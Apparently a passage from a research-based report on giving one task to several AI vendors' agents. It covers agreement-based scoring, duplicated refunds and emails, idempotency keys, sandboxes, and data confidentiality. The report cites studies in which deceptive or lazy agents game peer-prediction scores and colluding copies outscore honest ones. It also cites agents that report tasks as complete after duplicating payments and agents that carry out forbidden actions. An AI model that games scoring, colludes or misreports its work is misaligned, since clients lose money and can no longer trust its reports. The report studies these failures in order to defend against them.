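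Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on two translation tasks, seven summarising tasks and one set of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-4o mini played about 30 agents in each, some faithful and others lazy or deceptive. On average, the chance that two faithful texts scored higher than a faithful text paired with a lazy or deceptive one was 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure was 0.66 when the same model judged quality directly, even though it had the source and could compare each text with many others. On the reviews, the method's figure was only 0.54.

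In the news task, faithful summaries scored 0.70 on average and summaries written by people scored 0.64. Summaries that turned the news into a conspiracy theory scored 0.62, probably because they kept many of the article's details. Careful reviews of scientific papers scored 0.901 and low-effort ones 0.894, so a vendor that made little effort would have lost less than 1% of its score.

The method held up fairly well when Robertson and Koyejo altered the texts with odd capital letters, padding or inserted codes. On summaries of Reddit posts, its result fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. But those changes took no account of the source, and the researchers didn't test agents that pack a report with as many source details as possible, useful or not. A vendor paid by this score would have good reason to do that, because it could raise the score even if it made the report worse.

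### Matching without doing the work

All of these rules reward information that the vendors share, which may not be the information that the client wants. Gao and colleagues illustrate this objection with students who mark essays. Students can count grammatical mistakes quickly, and if they all mark by grammar, their marks agree closely. The vendors in the invoice example could do the same by answering "good" only when the invoice number is even. They would always match on the same invoice and match half of the time on different ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would pay them 0.5 times the stake, compared with 0.115 for honest work. The rule that pays more for rare answers would pay them 2 instead of 1.39.

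Gao and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this problem if it uses only the vendors' reports, without information about how the vendors' signals are distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish a careful judgement from a low-effort signal with the same statistical pattern, so vendors would earn the same for less work. Gao and colleagues also compare peer prediction with a flat fee plus a payment for matching a trusted check on a random sample of tasks. For the rules they examined, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best choice.

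People don't always find a low-effort signal to agree on. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the truthful-reporting studies offered many possible answers, which makes it harder to coordinate on one without talking.

Vendors that run the same model can earn more than independent vendors without coordinating. Suppose two vendors run a model that answers "good" for 82% of invoices and always gives the same answer for the same invoice. Their answers match 100% of the time on the same invoice and 70.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.295 times the stake, more than two and a half times what independent vendors earn. This happens whether the model analyzes each invoice thoroughly or superficially, and neither vendor has to cheat. The client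 can avoid this by never comparing vendors that share a model, if it can find out which ones do.

Paying for agreement could also make the panel less independent over time. A vendor choosing between two equally accurate models earns more with the one its rivals use, because it then shares their mistakes as well as their correct answers. For example, three of the five February functions wrongly gave 29 days for 1900. Under output agreement with a randomly chosen partner, the vendors of those three would match half the time on that year, while the two vendors with the right answer would match a quarter of the time.

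Collusion is less profitable when vendors don't know whose answers the client will compare with theirs, as Dasgupta and Ghosh assume. Suppose two of ten vendors agree to answer by invoice number, and the client pairs vendors at random for each invoice. Each colluder meets its partner one time in nine and earns nothing on average the rest of the time, so it earns 0.056 times the stake, compared with 0.115 if both worked honestly. Honest work is then the better choice for the pair if the stake is more than about 17 times the cost of effort, up from about nine times without collusion.

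Random pairing doesn't help if colluders are a large part of the pool. Qiu and colleagues tested four copies of one model, some instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four deceived, and the results were mixed when three did. Their theorems cover only a single participant deceiving alone, and the paper describes collusion as an open problem.

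Shnayder and colleagues point out that peer prediction is also limited by its assumption that participants care only about the payment. They give the example of someone who rates a restaurant dishonestly to bring it more business. Similarly, a vendor that recommends its own products in a research report may gain far more from sales than it loses in bonuses for agreement.

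## What goes wrong when every copy of the task acts on the real world?

Suppose a customer paid 40 euros for an order that never arrived, and the client tells agents from three vendors to refund the money. Each agent transfers 40 euros and reports that it has done so, so the customer receives 120 euros. The three reports match, but here their agreement means that the client has paid three times.

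A payment is a side effect, a change that an agent makes outside its own workspace. Voting works on programs and reports because the client can throw away the losing ones, but throwing away a report about a payment doesn't bring the money back. If two agents each send a customer 40 euros and a third sends 400, a majority vote correctly selects 40, but the customer has already received 480 euros.

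Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Atomix*. In a controlled test inside one program, between two and 16 parallel attempts, called branches, did the same work and a controller kept one. Three standard methods for rejecting or undoing changes, set up to protect only the database, let every losing branch's email go out. The table shows the number of unwanted emails in 200 trials for each number of branches. Atomix, which holds emails until the controller has chosen a winner, sent no unwanted emails.

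| Branches | Losing branches per trial | Emails from losing branches | With Atomix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 600 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 1,400 | 0 |
| 16 | 15 | 3,000 | 0 |

### When one agent changes what the others see

Some services block extra refunds. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a simulated billing service in which refunding a charge twice has the same effect as refunding it once. But this prevents extra refunds only if all the agents pick the same charge. One of Li's test tasks is to refund a duplicate charge and keep the original. If two agents did that task and chose different charges, the customer would get both payments back.

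The agents' reports may also stop being comparable. Suppose the first agent refunds a charge at 10:00, and the other two open the account at 10:01. They see the refund and report that the company owes nothing. All three reports are accurate, but the majority vote is that no refund is due. A client that trusts the vote might then reverse the refund.

Agents that act at nearly the same time cause a different problem, because one can change a record that another has already read and is still planning to update. Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on the same customer orders, some told to cancel an order and others to change its address. Locking an order only during each read or write left an average of 4.9 conflicts per run, such as an order that one agent had cancelled and another had then modified. Locking it for the whole job removed the conflicts but made agents wait for one another.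 When GPT-4o mini did the planning, there were three conflicts per run with four agents and seven with eight. Unlike these agents, copies of one task would have the same instructions, but they can also plan from outdated records.

Agents can interfere with each other even when they are only gathering information. Li's agents made 8.7 tool calls per task on average, so three copies would make about 26. If they make those calls within a minute and the service allows only 20, it will reject some of them, and one agent's report may contain less information regardless of its ability. An agent that puts a temporary hold on the last hotel room while it compares prices makes the hotel look full to the other two. A supplier who receives the same question from three agents may answer the first fully, the second briefly and the third not at all.

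### One key for all the vendors

An idempotency key is an identifier that a program sends with a request so that the service can ignore repeats. The service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key and details, the service returns the stored result and does nothing else. If the key matches but the details differ, a service that follows the payment company Stripe's rules, as Li's billing service does, rejects the second request.

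Li tested how much such keys help a single agent that retries a failed action, but did not test parallel copies. Nine models carried out twelve kinds of task, such as billing customers or announcing a software release, using six simulated services. During the task, one request went wrong in one of twelve ways. For example, the service might carry out the request but fail to confirm it. Li graded all 25,930 runs against a record of every action that had taken effect.

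When the action succeeded but the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had gone through before trying again. When the original request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests went through. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs, and the agent saw no error.

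Li also proves that looking things up can't solve the problem of delayed requests unless the delay has a known limit. After a timeout, an agent can't tell whether its request was lost or delayed. To finish the task, it must try again if the request was lost, so it will also try again if the request was delayed. Similarly, three agents working in parallel can all check for an earlier refund, find none, and send one each.

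Li then changed the services so that every action that needed a key could take one, and the models started using keys without any other help. The table shows how often an action happened more than once, averaged over four models.

| What went wrong | Few services accept keys | All accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Action done, confirmation lost | 9% | 4% |
| Action done, service reports an error | 21% | 6% |
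| Request takes effect late | 61% | 9% |
| Batch of changes stops halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents retried a late request with its original key 432 times, and the action never happened twice. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both times the action happened twice. Vendors that each make up their own keys would fail in the same way. The client therefore has to choose the key, for example from the order number and the word "refund", and tell every vendor to use it.

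A shared key works only if the service accepts keys. In the original version of Li's test, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. The vendors also have to split the work in the same way, since one refund of 40 euros doesn't match two refunds of 20. Even then, the service may act on the wrong answer. If one vendor asks for 40 euros and the other two ask for 36 after deducting postage, the service carries out whichever request arrives first and rejects any that differ, so the client gets the fastest vendor's answer even if most vendors gave a different one.

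The client also shouldn't rely on the artifacts to find out whether an action happened twice. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated an action. Most of those reports didn't mention any uncertainty, so the client has to check the service's own records.

### Giving each agent its own sandbox

A client can avoid duplicate actions by running each agent in a separate copy of the environment. It gives each agent a copy of the same data snapshot and replaces the email and payment services with simulated ones that only record requests. When the agents finish, the client compares the changes in each copy and the recorded requests, then applies one set of changes to the real data. The comparison also catches an agent that says it refunded one charge when it requested two refunds.

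The copies have to be identical, and it is hard to fully reset one copy between agents. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five failures in an agent's work, then tried to restore the files and continue. Two standard commands in Git, a tool that tracks changes to files, left a median of 73 differences, and the work couldn't continue in any of 15 trials. Adding a cleanup command removed the differences, but three trials still failed because Git doesn't fully restore file permissions. Their system, Cordon, keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer until it approves them, and it passed all 15 trials. The paper tested failures by one agent, not by parallel copies.

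Sandboxes work less well for systems the client doesn't own. A client can copy its own customer database but not a bank's or an airline's systems, and a simulated bank may accept a transfer that the real one would refuse. The real data also keeps changing while the agents work. If they start from a snapshot taken at 10:00 and a colleague refunds the customer at 10:20, applying the winning agent's refund at 11:00 refunds the customer a second time.

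### Propose, vote, then execute once

The simplest remedy is to have the agents recommend an action and let only the client's program carry it out. The client gives the agents permission to read the account but not to change it, so even an agent that ignores its instructions can't pay anyone. Each agent returns a proposal in a fixed form that lists the action, the charge, the amount, the reason and what it saw in the account. The client then counts the proposals as votes. If there is no majority, it can ask a person, because no one has acted on the account yet.

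If there is a winning answer, one executor carries it out. The executor should be an ordinary program, since the decision has already been made and a model might change the details. It first checks that the account still matches the agents' description, then sends the request once, with one key.

Li's results apply directly to this last step, because the executor is a single sender that may have to retry. When Li added automatic resending of requests that time out, which many programs do, the share of runs that completed the task without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. If the service doesn't accept keys, the executor can wait before checking whether the first request took effect. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour led to the right result in only 84% of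 runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When software attached keys automatically, 94% of runs led to the right result, and the average run took a minute and a half.

Letting an agent act before the vote if it seems confident would bring back some of the harm. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar shortcut for one agent. To save time, a system guessed the agent's next tool call from similar past calls and ran it before the model had confirmed it. In 400 calls, running every guess led to 124 wrong irreversible actions on average. Running the irreversible ones only when the past call was very similar still led to 40. Holding back every call that its tool's description marked as unsafe necessarily led to none, but delayed about 41 correct calls. Similarity to a past call isn't the same as an agent's stated confidence, but an action can be wrong even when either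 is high.

Proposals work well for a single refund but less well when one action depends on the result of another. An agent planning a trip may need the airline's confirmed arrival time before it can book a hotel. The method also requires vendors willing to stop at a proposal. If a vendor sells finished bookings through its own account, the client can't take away its permission to book.

### Holding effects back until the client chooses

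Atomix lets the agents continue as if they had acted. Every tool call goes through an adapter, a small piece of code that records what the call affects and whether it can be undone. Reversible calls, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation, run immediately. Atomix stores file changes that can wait. It holds back irreversible calls, such as emails, and tells the agent that the message is queued.

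When an attempt ends, Atomix closes the attempt's list of effects so that the attempt can't add more. Atomix then waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. If the attempt wins, Atomix sends the emails it held back and keeps the bookings. If the attempt loses, Atomix deletes those emails and cancels the bookings.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out, 100 of them from losing branches and the rest from causes such as timeouts and outdated data. Atomix sent none of them, a system that tried to undo effects afterwards sent 400, and a system with no protection sent all 500. Every system also delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods stopped all the unwanted emails too, once the researchers had adapted them to the email tool, so the main advantage of Atomix is that it needs less code for each tool,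 about 17 lines compared with 30 to 50.

Cordon also holds external actions in a list called an outbox, but it checks the whole task before releasing any of them. It tracks which results an action depends on, so it can stop a message that summarises a file containing a password. An ordinary agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45 risky tasks that Chen and colleagues designed. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of these actions, and Cordon stopped all 45. Tasks took 31 seconds on average when a person approved every flagged action, up from 26 seconds without Cordon. These tests involved one agent per task and measured forbidden actions, so they don't show how well Cordon would handle duplicates. A client could in principle give each vendor its own outbox and release only the winner's actions.

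Both systems can hold back only the calls that pass through them. An opaque agent that sends email from the vendor's own servers bypasses the adapter, so the client has to supply the tools and persuade the vendor to use them. The adapters also have to label tools correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues mislabeled a tool, 17 of 200 irreversible actions got through. And if the winning attempt includes two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, because no system outside the services can make them succeed or fail together.

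An agent also can't get a reply to an email that is still in a queue, so holding emails back works for a confirmation at the end of a task but not for a question the agent needs answered partway through.

### Undoing the losing actions

If the agents have already acted, the client can try to undo the losing agents' work with compensating actions, such as refunding a charge or cancelling a booking. In the test with parallel branches, a system that used this method left no database or file changes from the losing branches, but it couldn't take back any emails.

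Some reversals cost money, like a cancellation fee, and some come too late. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer paid twice for a while. Reversals can also fail. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of them fail, 43 of 600 attempts left effects that were not undone.

The order of changes matters too, because undoing a losing agent's change can erase the winner's. Suppose a losing agent changes a customer's address from Oak Street to Elm Street, and the winning agent then changes it to Elm Street 5. If the client undoes the losing change by restoring Oak Street, the winner's correction is lost. Even a successful reversal doesn't repair the comparison between agents. If two agents book the last two hotel rooms, the third will report that the hotel is full, and cancelling a booking afterwards doesn't change that report.

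### Why three agents can't negotiate with one person

Suppose a company wants a lower rent and asks three agents to negotiate with its landlord. One offers 2,000 euros a month, another 2,200 and the third 2,300. The landlord now knows that the company will pay at least 2,300 and has no reason to consider the lower offers. Running the agents one after another doesn't help, because the landlord remembers the earlier negotiations. A model playing the landlord could help test an opening letter, but its answers wouldn't show what the real landlord would accept.

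Only one agent can speak to the landlord, but the others could vote on each message. Every agent proposes the next message, the client sends one, and all the agents receive the landlord's reply. With three agents, ten messages take 30 proposals and ten decisions, and under A2A each proposal may be a separate task. Letters are no easier to vote on than reports, so the client has to hold the vote on the amount offered or use a model to choose. An agent whose proposal loses has to continue from a letter it wouldn't have written. If the first winning letter threatens to leave and the second offers a long lease, the landlord may stop taking either seriously.

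Voting on each step makes more sense when every step has a right answer, as in the million-step puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved. Suppose a task takes nine steps, about the average in Li's test, with two options at each step, and each agent independently chooses wrongly 5% of the time. One agent gets all nine steps right 63% of the time. Three agents taking a majority vote at every step get all nine right 94% of the time.

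Voting at every step takes three times as many model calls, and every step has to wait for the slowest agent. If a step usually takes ten seconds but takes a minute one time in ten, nine steps take an average of 135 seconds with one agent and 212 seconds with three that wait for one another. The agents disagree at least once in 75% of tasks, so a client that asks a person about every split vote would interrupt someone in all of those tasks.

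For a negotiation, it is probably better to use the extra agents before and after the conversation. Each can separately research local rents and suggest an opening offer and an upper limit, and the client can compare their suggestions without the landlord seeing any of them. One agent or person then negotiates with the landlord. Before anyone signs, the other agents can check the draft lease against the agreed terms.

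## What is exposed when a confidential task goes to several vendors?

A client that asks three vendors' agents to check a draft lease must give the lease to three companies. Using several vendors protects against a wrong or missing answer, but a leak at any one of them exposes the whole document.

If vendor i leaks the task with probability pᵢ, and the vendors leak independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

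1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The other vendors can outvote a wrong answer but can't undo a leak, so each added vendor increases the risk to a confidential task. If each vendor independently has a 1% chance of leaking the task, the chance that at least one does is 2.97% with three vendors and 4.9% with five. If one of the three is careless and has a 5% chance, the total for three rises to 6.9%.

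Suppose again that three agents are each right 80% of the time, so a majority vote removes 9.6 percentage points of error. If each vendor leaks one task in 100, hiring two extra vendors adds about two points of leak risk. Even free extra copies would then do more harm than good if a leak were more than about 4.9 times as harmful as a wrong answer. If each vendor leaked only one task in 1,000, that threshold would be about 48 times. Clients rarely have a reliable figure for how often vendors leak, so they have to guess whether the extra vendors are worth the risk.

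Shared causes of failure weaken a vote, but they make a leak somewhat less likely. If three vendors each have a 1% risk of a leak, and half of that risk comes from a cloud company that hosts all three, the chance of a leak falls from 3% to 2%. Calling the third vendor only when the first two disagree also lowers the chance, from 3% to 2.3% if each agent is right 80% of the time.

Secret sharing, a cryptographic method that Adi Shamir and George Blakley each invented in 1979, splits a secret among several holders so that no single share reveals anything about it. To share a number between 0 and 99 among three holders, a program picks two random numbers in that range as the first two shares, then sets the third so that the last two digits of the total equal the secret. Recovering the secret takes all three shares, so if each holder independently leaks 1% of the time, the secret gets out once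 in a million. Another version lets any two of the three holders recover the secret, so the client can lose one share, but the secret gets out about 0.03% of the time.

Secret sharing suits storage. An agent can't review a third of a number, and redundant delegation needs each agent to understand the whole task.

### What a vendor receives and keeps

A vendor may receive the task description, the client's files and a login for the client's systems. Its agent makes more copies of this information in logs, working files and saved conversations. It may also pass details to other companies. For example, if a client hopes to buy a firm and the agent searches the web for it, the search provider learns that someone is interested in that firm.

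OpenAI's guide to data controls shows how long OpenAI could keep submitted material under its November 2026 default settings for developers using its models through its API.

| Material | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it |
| Saved state of an agent that OpenAI hosts | Until the customer deletes it |
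| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or a chosen expiry date passes |
| Files in the temporary container where the agent runs code | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it |
| Data sent to another company's tools | Depends on that company |

If a client sends one task a day to a vendor that keeps prompts for 30 days, a break-in at the vendor would expose about 30 tasks. If the vendor keeps files until someone deletes them, the break-in would expose every file the client forgot to delete.

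OpenAI approves some customers for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of its abuse logs. But its hosted agents and uploaded files aren't eligible, so approved customers who use them can still leave copies of their content with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for particular models after notifying the customer in writing.

The strongest models may come with stricter data retention rules. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The rule applies on every platform, so a client can't avoid it by using Fable through Amazon's or Google's cloud. In August 2026, OpenAI began testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests but sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios'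 *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

In September, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had changed course after companies objected, but the headline overstates the change. In late November, Anthropic's policy was still to retain data for 30 days by default, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers. Anthropic was also introducing a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. A client that checked each vendor's terms in spring would have had to check them again in summer and autumn.

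Both companies' business terms rule out training on customers' content by default. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also treat that content as confidential, though Anthropic may disclose it if a court orders it to. The business terms don't cover consumer products such as Claude.ai. OpenAI's consumer terms let the company use content to develop and improve its services. An employee who pastes a confidential task into three personal accounts may give up protections the employer has paid for.

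A vendor that promises confidentiality may still not pay for the damage from a leak. Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability for most claims to the fees of the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. A client that spent 2,000 euros on Claude in a year could recover at most about that much for a leaked takeover plan, unless the law overrides the limit. With three vendors, it would also have to find out which one leaked the plan. Putting a different harmless invented detail, such as a fictional supplier, in each copy can make this easier. The client can also give each vendor its own login, with access only to what the task needs, and cancel it afterwards.

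Giving a task to two agents can expose it to more than two companies. In July 2026, GitHub listed OpenAI and GitHub's own Azure infrastructure as hosts for the OpenAI models in Copilot, and Amazon, Anthropic and Google as hosts for the Claude models. A developer who gives one issue to both Codex and Claude may therefore send code to machines run by five companies, including GitHub's owner, Microsoft. GitHub has zero-retention agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Anthropic agreement doesn't cover Claude Fable 5 or some features still in testing.

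### When a rival reads the results

If the client uses another vendor's model to judge or merge the results, that vendor also receives those results, which may quote the confidential files at length. Adding a separate judge to three agents makes four recipients and raises the chance of a leak from 3% to 3.9%. In Wu and colleagues' merging system, xAI's Grok read answers written by the models of three rival companies.

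Clients are usually free to share the artifacts because business terms such as Anthropic's give customers ownership of the outputs, but some later uses may break a contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models, and from helping anyone else do so. A June 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars customers, with some exceptions, from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's.

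Comparing three patches and keeping one doesn't train a model, so it shouldn't raise this problem. The case is less clear for a client that saves every artifact, records which was right and trains its own model to choose or merge answers. Selling that model as an agent comes much closer to what the terms forbid. Using an in-house model as the judge keeps the artifacts away from rival vendors.

### What the law requires

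If the task contains personal data about people in the EU, the client will normally be the controller under the General Data Protection Regulation, because it decides why and how to use the data. A vendor that works on the data for the client is a processor. Article 28 lets a controller use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of lawful handling, and it requires a binding contract with each one. The contract must limit the processor to the controller's documented instructions and cover confidentiality, security, audits, and the deletion or return of the data when the work ends.

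Under the same article, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor, or subprocessor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about planned changes and give it a chance to object. The processor must place the same data protection duties on the subprocessor, and remains fully liable to the controller if the subprocessor fails to meet them.

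Under OpenAI's (2025) contract for business customers, for example, customers give general authorisation for the subprocessors on OpenAI's list. OpenAI announces changes in ways such as a blog post or an email to customers who subscribe, and a customer has 30 days to object. If the two sides can't settle the objection, either may end the part of the service that needs the new subprocessor. OpenAI accepts liability for its subprocessors, subject to the limits in its main agreement.

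A client with three vendors has three such contracts to sign and three subprocessor lists to watch. Buying several models through one company reduces the paperwork. Microsoft's Model Council, for example, sends one question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent. Anthropic is Microsoft's subprocessor, so Microsoft's data protection terms cover the Claude agent and the customer doesn't need a separate contract with Anthropic. Microsoft also keeps a public list of its AI subprocessors, and customers can subscribe to changes.

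According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, the data still leaves Microsoft's Azure cloud for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States. Microsoft excludes the Claude models from its commitment to keep European customers' data within the EU, and turns them off by default for customers in the EU and the UK. It turns them on by default for most other commercial customers, so an administrator outside Europe who never checks this setting may have approved a second recipient without noticing.

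Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information counts as a trade secret only if its holder has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of the same year similarly requires "reasonable measures". Sending a secret formula to three vendors that are bound to confidentiality doesn't automatically end its protection, but if one of them hasn't promised confidentiality, an opponent would have a good argument that the client didn't protect the formula. What counts as reasonable depends on the case, and each added vendor has its own terms that the client may have to defend in court.

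The secret may also belong to someone else. A company that wants to buy a smaller firm usually signs an agreement before it sees the firm's accounts, and that agreement may allow it to share them only with named advisers. Under Anthropic's terms, customers promise that they have the rights to submit whatever they send. Uploading the accounts could therefore break the company's agreements with both the firm and the vendor.

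### Removing the sensitive details

A client can try to remove confidential details before sending the task. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested ways to do this on 1,300 invented prompts containing 4,014 marked sensitive details. Their software runs on the client's own machine and replaces each detail it detects with a labelled placeholder, such as one for the first email address, then restores the original when the answer returns. A small local model can also rewrite the prompt in vaguer words, or answer it locally so that the prompt never leaves the machine.

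The table shows the share of details that still reached the cloud. A detail counts if the outgoing text contained all of it or at least four consecutive characters of it.

| Protection | Personal details | Passwords and keys | People or firms described but not named | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace fixed patterns, such as email addresses | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Also replace names and places that a language tool recognises | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
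| Also rewrite the prompt | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Also answer easy prompts locally | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

Most of the gain in the last row comes from prompts that never left the machine. The local model answered 94% of the prompts with personal details and 38% of the prompts with private code. Agyemang and colleagues didn't measure how good its answers were, and when the client answers a prompt locally, there are no vendors' answers to compare.

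Redaction can only remove what it detects. The tool missed 79.8% of employee numbers until the researchers added a pattern for their format, after which it missed none. Identifying descriptions were much harder to remove. For example, "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor" identifies someone even without the company's name. A model that read 20 such prompts could still identify the person or organisation in 95% of them after redaction, and in all of them after rewriting. If the task concerns an unannounced takeover, the description of the deal may itself be confidential.

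Redaction also made the answers worse. A judging model preferred the answer generated from the unredacted prompt 75% to 80% of the time. The tests had only 20 to 50 prompts each and used small models as both writers and judges. Frontier models may handle placeholders better.

*SplitAgent* (Jianshu She, 2026) adapts the redaction to the task. An agent on the client's side redacts the text, and a stronger model in the cloud works on the result. The agent keeps the structure of the clauses in a contract review but hides the parties, sums and dates, while in a code review it keeps the syntax and hides the credentials.

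| Method | Task accuracy | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Send everything to the cloud | 92.5% | 0% |
| SplitAgent | 83.8% | 90.1% |
| Fixed redaction rules | 73.2% | 79.7% |
| Keep everything local | 69.2% | 100% |

She generated the documents artificially and her or his tables give no sample sizes, so the ranking is more useful than the exact figures.

If three agents are each right 83.8% of the time on redacted text and err independently, their majority is right 93.0% of the time, barely above the 92.5% for one agent with the full text. But all three receive the same redacted text, so they are likely to share the errors that redaction causes. If the whole drop from 92.5% to 83.8% comes from details that every agent lacks, the majority is right only 89.1% of the time, and the client would get more accurate answers by sending the full text to one vendor.

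Redaction can also hide the differences that make a comparison useful. In one of SplitAgent's examples, a payment is due by March 15, and the redacted contract gives the date only as "DATE_Q1". If another clause gave the deadline as March 31, both dates would become the same placeholder. None of the agents could notice the conflict, so their agreement that the contract is consistent would not be evidence that it is. Placeholders that keep the order of the dates, such as "day 1" and "day 17", would avoid this. The client could also multiply all the sums of money by one secret number, which keeps their ratios but hides whether a sum crosses a tax threshold.

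Some systems add random noise instead. In differential privacy, a number called ε limits how much a release can reveal about any one record, and smaller values are safer. Several releases of the same data add up:

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

If the client adds fresh noise for each of three vendors at ε = 0.5, the privacy guarantee weakens to ε = 1.5 against anyone who obtains all three copies, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. Sending all three vendors the same noisy copy keeps the total at 0.5, but the noise can then mislead every agent in the same way, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

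Confidential data is easier to protect when the agents are writing programs than when they are writing reports. The billing company can send each vendor the task description with invented examples instead of real invoices. It can then run the three programs on the real invoices itself, on a machine without a network connection. This reveals no confidential data to the vendors, as long as the description isn't confidential too.

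### Extra copies without extra recipients

A client can run an open-weight model, which anyone may download, on its own computers. Using one outside vendor alongside any number of in-house copies leaves the risk of a vendor leak at 1%. The in-house model's errors are also more likely to differ from the vendor's than those of a second product built on the vendor's model.

An in-house model may be much weaker than a vendor's, however. In the SplitAgent tests, the local system was right 69.2% of the time and the full cloud system 92.5%. If two in-house models at 69.2% voted with a vendor at 92.5%, and all erred independently, the majority would be right only 87.3% of the time. The client should therefore use the in-house model to flag doubtful answers, not to vote. With two possible answers, one in-house model would disagree with the vendor on 34% of tasks, including 69% of those the vendor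 got wrong. When the two agreed, only 3.5% of the answers would be wrong, compared with 7.5% of the vendor's answers overall. A stronger open-weight model would raise fewer false alarms.

A company that already holds the material can also run the second model. GitHub offers Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on servers that GitHub and Microsoft manage, and doesn't send prompts to Moonshot. A customer whose code is already on GitHub can therefore use a model from another developer without adding another recipient. GitHub warns that this model may be more likely than other Copilot models to produce harmful content.

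Confidential computing is the only one of these protections that would let several outside vendors work on the full text. The model runs inside an enclave, a part of the processor and memory that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. Before sending anything, the client checks a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the code in the enclave. Agyemang and colleagues built this check, which added less than a tenth of a second per request, but they didn't run a model in an enclave. Every agent receives the original text, so their answers can still be compared. The client still has to trust the hardware's maker, and an agent that searches the web or calls an outside tool sends data out of the enclave.

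Other methods hide the text mathematically, but none is ready for this use. Agyemang and colleagues put the overhead of running a large model on encrypted data at 10,000 to 100,000 times ordinary use. Computing on secret shares spread over several servers has an overhead of 100 to 1,000 times. Secret sharing also produces one answer from one model, so the client would still have nothing to compare.

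### Splitting the task

A client could instead divide the material, so that one vendor sees the firm's accounts, another its patents and a third its employment contracts. This limits what any one leak reveals, but no two agents answer the same question, so the client can't check one answer against another. Each agent may also miss connections between the parts, such as a patent lawsuit for which the firm has set aside no money in its accounts.

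Suppose each of three vendors leaks 1% of the time and the material has three equal parts.

| Arrangement | Answers per question | Chance that a given part leaks | Share of the material that one vendor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to one vendor | 1 | 1% | All |
| One part to each vendor | 1 | 1% | One third |
| Each part to two vendors | 2 | 2% | Two thirds |
| Everything to all three | 3 | 3% | All |

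If the client sends each part to two vendors, it can notice disagreements but can't settle them by a vote. Usually some parts are more sensitive than others, so it makes more sense to duplicate only the harmless ones. All three vendors can research the firm's market, competitors and published patents without its private files. The client then gives the unpublished accounts to one vendor under a suitable contract and checks that vendor's work with an in-house model or an accountant.
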